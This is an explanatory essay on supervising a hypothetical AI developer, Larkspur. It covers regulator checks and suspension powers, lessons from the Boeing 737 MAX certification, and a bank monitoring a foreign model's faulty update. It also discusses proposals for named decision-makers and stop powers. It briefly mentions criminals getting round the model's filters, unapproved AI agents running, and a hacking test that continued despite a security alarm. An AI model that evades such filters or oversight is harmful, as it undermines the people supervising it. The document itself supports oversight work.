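For the fourth, the supervisor can use digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file, and which change if the file does. The supervisor can tell from a fingerprint that Larkspur has altered a filter, but not whether the change matters, so an engineer still has to check it. Larkspur should be free to install an urgent safety fix at once and explain it the next day.

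Suspension needs the most care, because hospitals and banks may depend on the model. The supervisor should usually start by suspending access for the smallest group of users needed to contain the problem. The official on duty could be allowed to suspend the model for 72 hours. After that, the head of the agency would have to confirm the order with written reasons, and Larkspur could challenge it in court.

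### The Boeing 737 MAX

A small agency with five conditions to check will be tempted to let Larkspur's own staff do most of the checking. American aviation has worked this way for decades. The FAA authorises a group of Boeing employees, who remain on Boeing's payroll, to do some of its certification work as legal representatives of the government.

The 737 MAX, a new version of an old airliner, had software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

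Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). They also found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA didn't pass on information that could have made the plane safer. In some of these cases, according to Business Jet Traveler, an employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but never told the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design enough to address those concerns.

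Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from the crashes that someone other than the manufacturer must do the checking, but the lack of an independent checker is only part of the explanation. Good Morning America reported that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said of the plane that "it was compliant and not safe". Independent inspectors who checked only whether the MAX met the rules might have approved it too. An AI supervisor could make the same mistake with Larkspur, so it needs to compare forecasts with what happens, as well as check whether conditions are met.

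In November 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing an airworthiness certificate for each finished MAX. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information, gives the FAA more control over which of their employees act on its behalf, and protects those employees from interference by their managers. In 2022 the FAA also took over issuing certificates for the 787 because of production defects.

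FAA officials tried to return that job to Boeing in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787, according to the travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026). The attempt stopped in January 2024 because a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight.

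The FAA then tried a better method, in which its inspectors and Boeing's staff issued certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. After eight months, the FAA (2026) said it had seen comparable production quality whichever group issued them, and on July 20, 2026, it let Boeing issue all of them again. The agency still inspects and audits Boeing's production.

This comparison is useful evidence about how Boeing builds planes but little evidence about how it designs them, and the flaw behind the two crashes was in the design. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, so they may have been especially careful.

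Still, the FAA can't do everything itself. View from the Wing reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, compared with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. An AI agency would probably face a similar imbalance. It could let Larkspur run routine tests but repeat a random sample of them itself. It should keep the most dangerous tests and the design of the safeguards for its own staff. Any Larkspur employee who acts for the agency should be able to call it directly, and Larkspur shouldn't be able to dismiss that person without the agency's agreement.

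### Who should do what

Larkspur and its supervisor aren't the only parties with a duty to watch the model. Ziosi and colleagues match unsolved problems in managing AI risk to the organisations best placed to solve them, but they left out monitoring and review to keep their study manageable. A reasonable division would be:

| Party | Main duty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Monitors the model across all customers, fixes faults and withdraws it if necessary | Can't see everything customers do with its answers |
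| Deployer | Restricts what the model can do in its own business, checks the results and keeps a way of working without it | Can't change the model or see its internal records |
| Cloud provider | Knows who rents large amounts of computing power, protects the weights stored with it and cuts off a customer on a lawful order | Isn't qualified to judge whether a model is safe |
| Evaluator | Tests the model and its safeguards, and reports to the developer and regulator at the same time | Can't stop a release unless a law or contract says so |
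| Regulator | Sets conditions, checks them and suspends the model if necessary | Has little power over companies abroad |
| State | Gives the regulator powers and money, and makes agreements with other countries | Can't watch each model from day to day |

The state's duty resembles that of a country that sponsors seabed mining, which has to pass suitable laws and enforce them.

Several parties will often hold different evidence about the same incident. If criminals use Larkspur's model to rob a bank, Larkspur may see a strange series of questions, while the bank sees only the missing money. The regulator should be able to get both sets of records and put them together.

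Deployers have work to do before they could supply theirs. In a 2026 survey cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 82% of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running, and only one in five had a procedure for retiring them. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough. The proposed remedy would take little effort. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it.

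### A bank with a foreign developer

Suppose a bank in Kenya uses Larkspur's model to decide disputed card payments. Kenya's central bank can inspect the bank and order it to stop using the model, but it can't order Larkspur, an American company, to fix anything. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) describes this situation, where an institution answers to its own regulator while an outside supplier controls the model, its updates and its internal records.

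One Monday, Larkspur updates the model, and the new version accepts customers' claims too readily. The bank handles 4,000 disputes a day, averaging $80 each. The old version wrongly paid 1% of them, costing the bank $3,200 a day, while the new one wrongly pays 10%, costing $32,000 a day.

The bank can notice this without seeing inside the model. Its staff could recheck 100 randomly chosen decisions each day and raise an alarm if they found four or more wrong payments. They would have a false alarm about one day in 50 with the old version, and a 99% chance of catching the problem on the first day with the new one. The bank could also put its own software between the model and the payment system to hold any refund above a set amount until a person approves it. The central bank can require both measures because they are rules for the bank.

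Whether the bank can get Larkspur to explain or repair the fault depends on their contract. The contract should give the bank notice of updates, the right to keep the old version for 90 days, incident reports within 24 hours, and permission to share an evaluator's findings with the central bank. Larkspur might ignore a single bank that asked for these terms. The central bank could make Larkspur more likely to agree by requiring every Kenyan bank to include them, and more likely still by agreeing on the same terms with other African central banks.

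If criminals found a way round Larkspur's filters that worked everywhere, only Larkspur or the American government could respond for all of the company's customers. Larkspur's American supervisor should therefore have a list of foreign regulators to warn, and Larkspur should have to tell the supervisor which countries are affected when it reports an incident.

The central bank also needs to know how many banks use the same model. Ordering them all to stop using it on the same day could do more damage than the fault. If a clerk can settle 40 disputes a day, this bank alone would need 100 clerks to replace the model. A plan to return to manual work is of little use unless the bank has tried it.

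The European Union has given its financial supervisors more direct powers. Since 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has let them designate technology suppliers as critical to the financial system, inspect those suppliers and make recommendations to them. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using a supplier that ignores the recommendations. The threat works because the EU is a large market, and Kenya would have much less leverage on its own.

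### Named people, a stop and two clocks

A country can take years to pass the laws that such supervision needs. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures that laboratories could begin before those laws pass. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

The first measure is to make a named person responsible for every important decision, including those made long before a release. Before acting, the laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would see a summary that named the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that a junior engineer could object safely.

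The second is a supervisor inside the laboratory with an employee's access, paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access to embedded evaluators but haven't said that those evaluators could stop anything. This supervisor could stop three things: a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, the release of a model above a set level of ability, and the use of agents outside an isolated test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

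The third measure is to publish how long the laboratory took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. Suppose Larkspur finishes a model every 45 days and one team needs 60 days to check each. The team would finish checking the first model 60 days after it was ready, but the eighth 165 days after it was ready, by which time Larkspur would have completed three newer ones. A second team would stop the queue from growing.

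Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to say in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next big step. They don't claim that checking must take less time than building, and they accept that a quick review can be excellent and a long one poor. Naming the checks in advance is probably the more valuable half of the measure, because a company can shorten the checking time by checking less.

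A laboratory could publish the names and the two times within a week. Granting the power to stop work would require a contract, and the authors accept that lasting supervision would require a law.

A contract binds only companies willing to sign it, and even they could withdraw or move the work abroad if a stop threatened years of effort. The paper suggests that investors, insurers and cloud providers could make supervision a condition of doing business, and that the stops should take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. Cloud providers are an awkward choice because some of the largest own stakes in AI laboratories. The contract could also require a year's notice to withdraw and keep any existing stop in force during that year, but none of these measures would constrain a reckless laboratory that never signed.

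The paper cites the New York clearing house, which inspected its member banks before the United States had a central bank and could suspend or expel those that failed. Expulsion hurt because the banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another, but rival AI laboratories have no comparable need for one another. The paper's evidence also shows that legal powers aren't enough if nobody uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

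Naming people can also create scapegoats. Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee over the 737 MAX, a technical pilot. His lawyers argued that he was taking the blame for others, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. At OpenAI, the staff on call in June 2026 advised that the hacking test didn't have to stop for a security alarm. A record naming only them would have left out the people who had designed the test environment or had the authority to rebuild it.

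Rosenbacke and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the named person to be senior, and by judging how the person made the decision instead of how it turned out. A manager who disclosed the evidence and answered every warning in writing would have a defence even if the model later caused harm. This is fair, but it could encourage managers to collect paperwork and avoid decisions that would be hard to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such managers to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

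A named person also needs the power to refuse. If Larkspur's release manager won't sign because the tests are unfinished, and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the record should name the chief executive.
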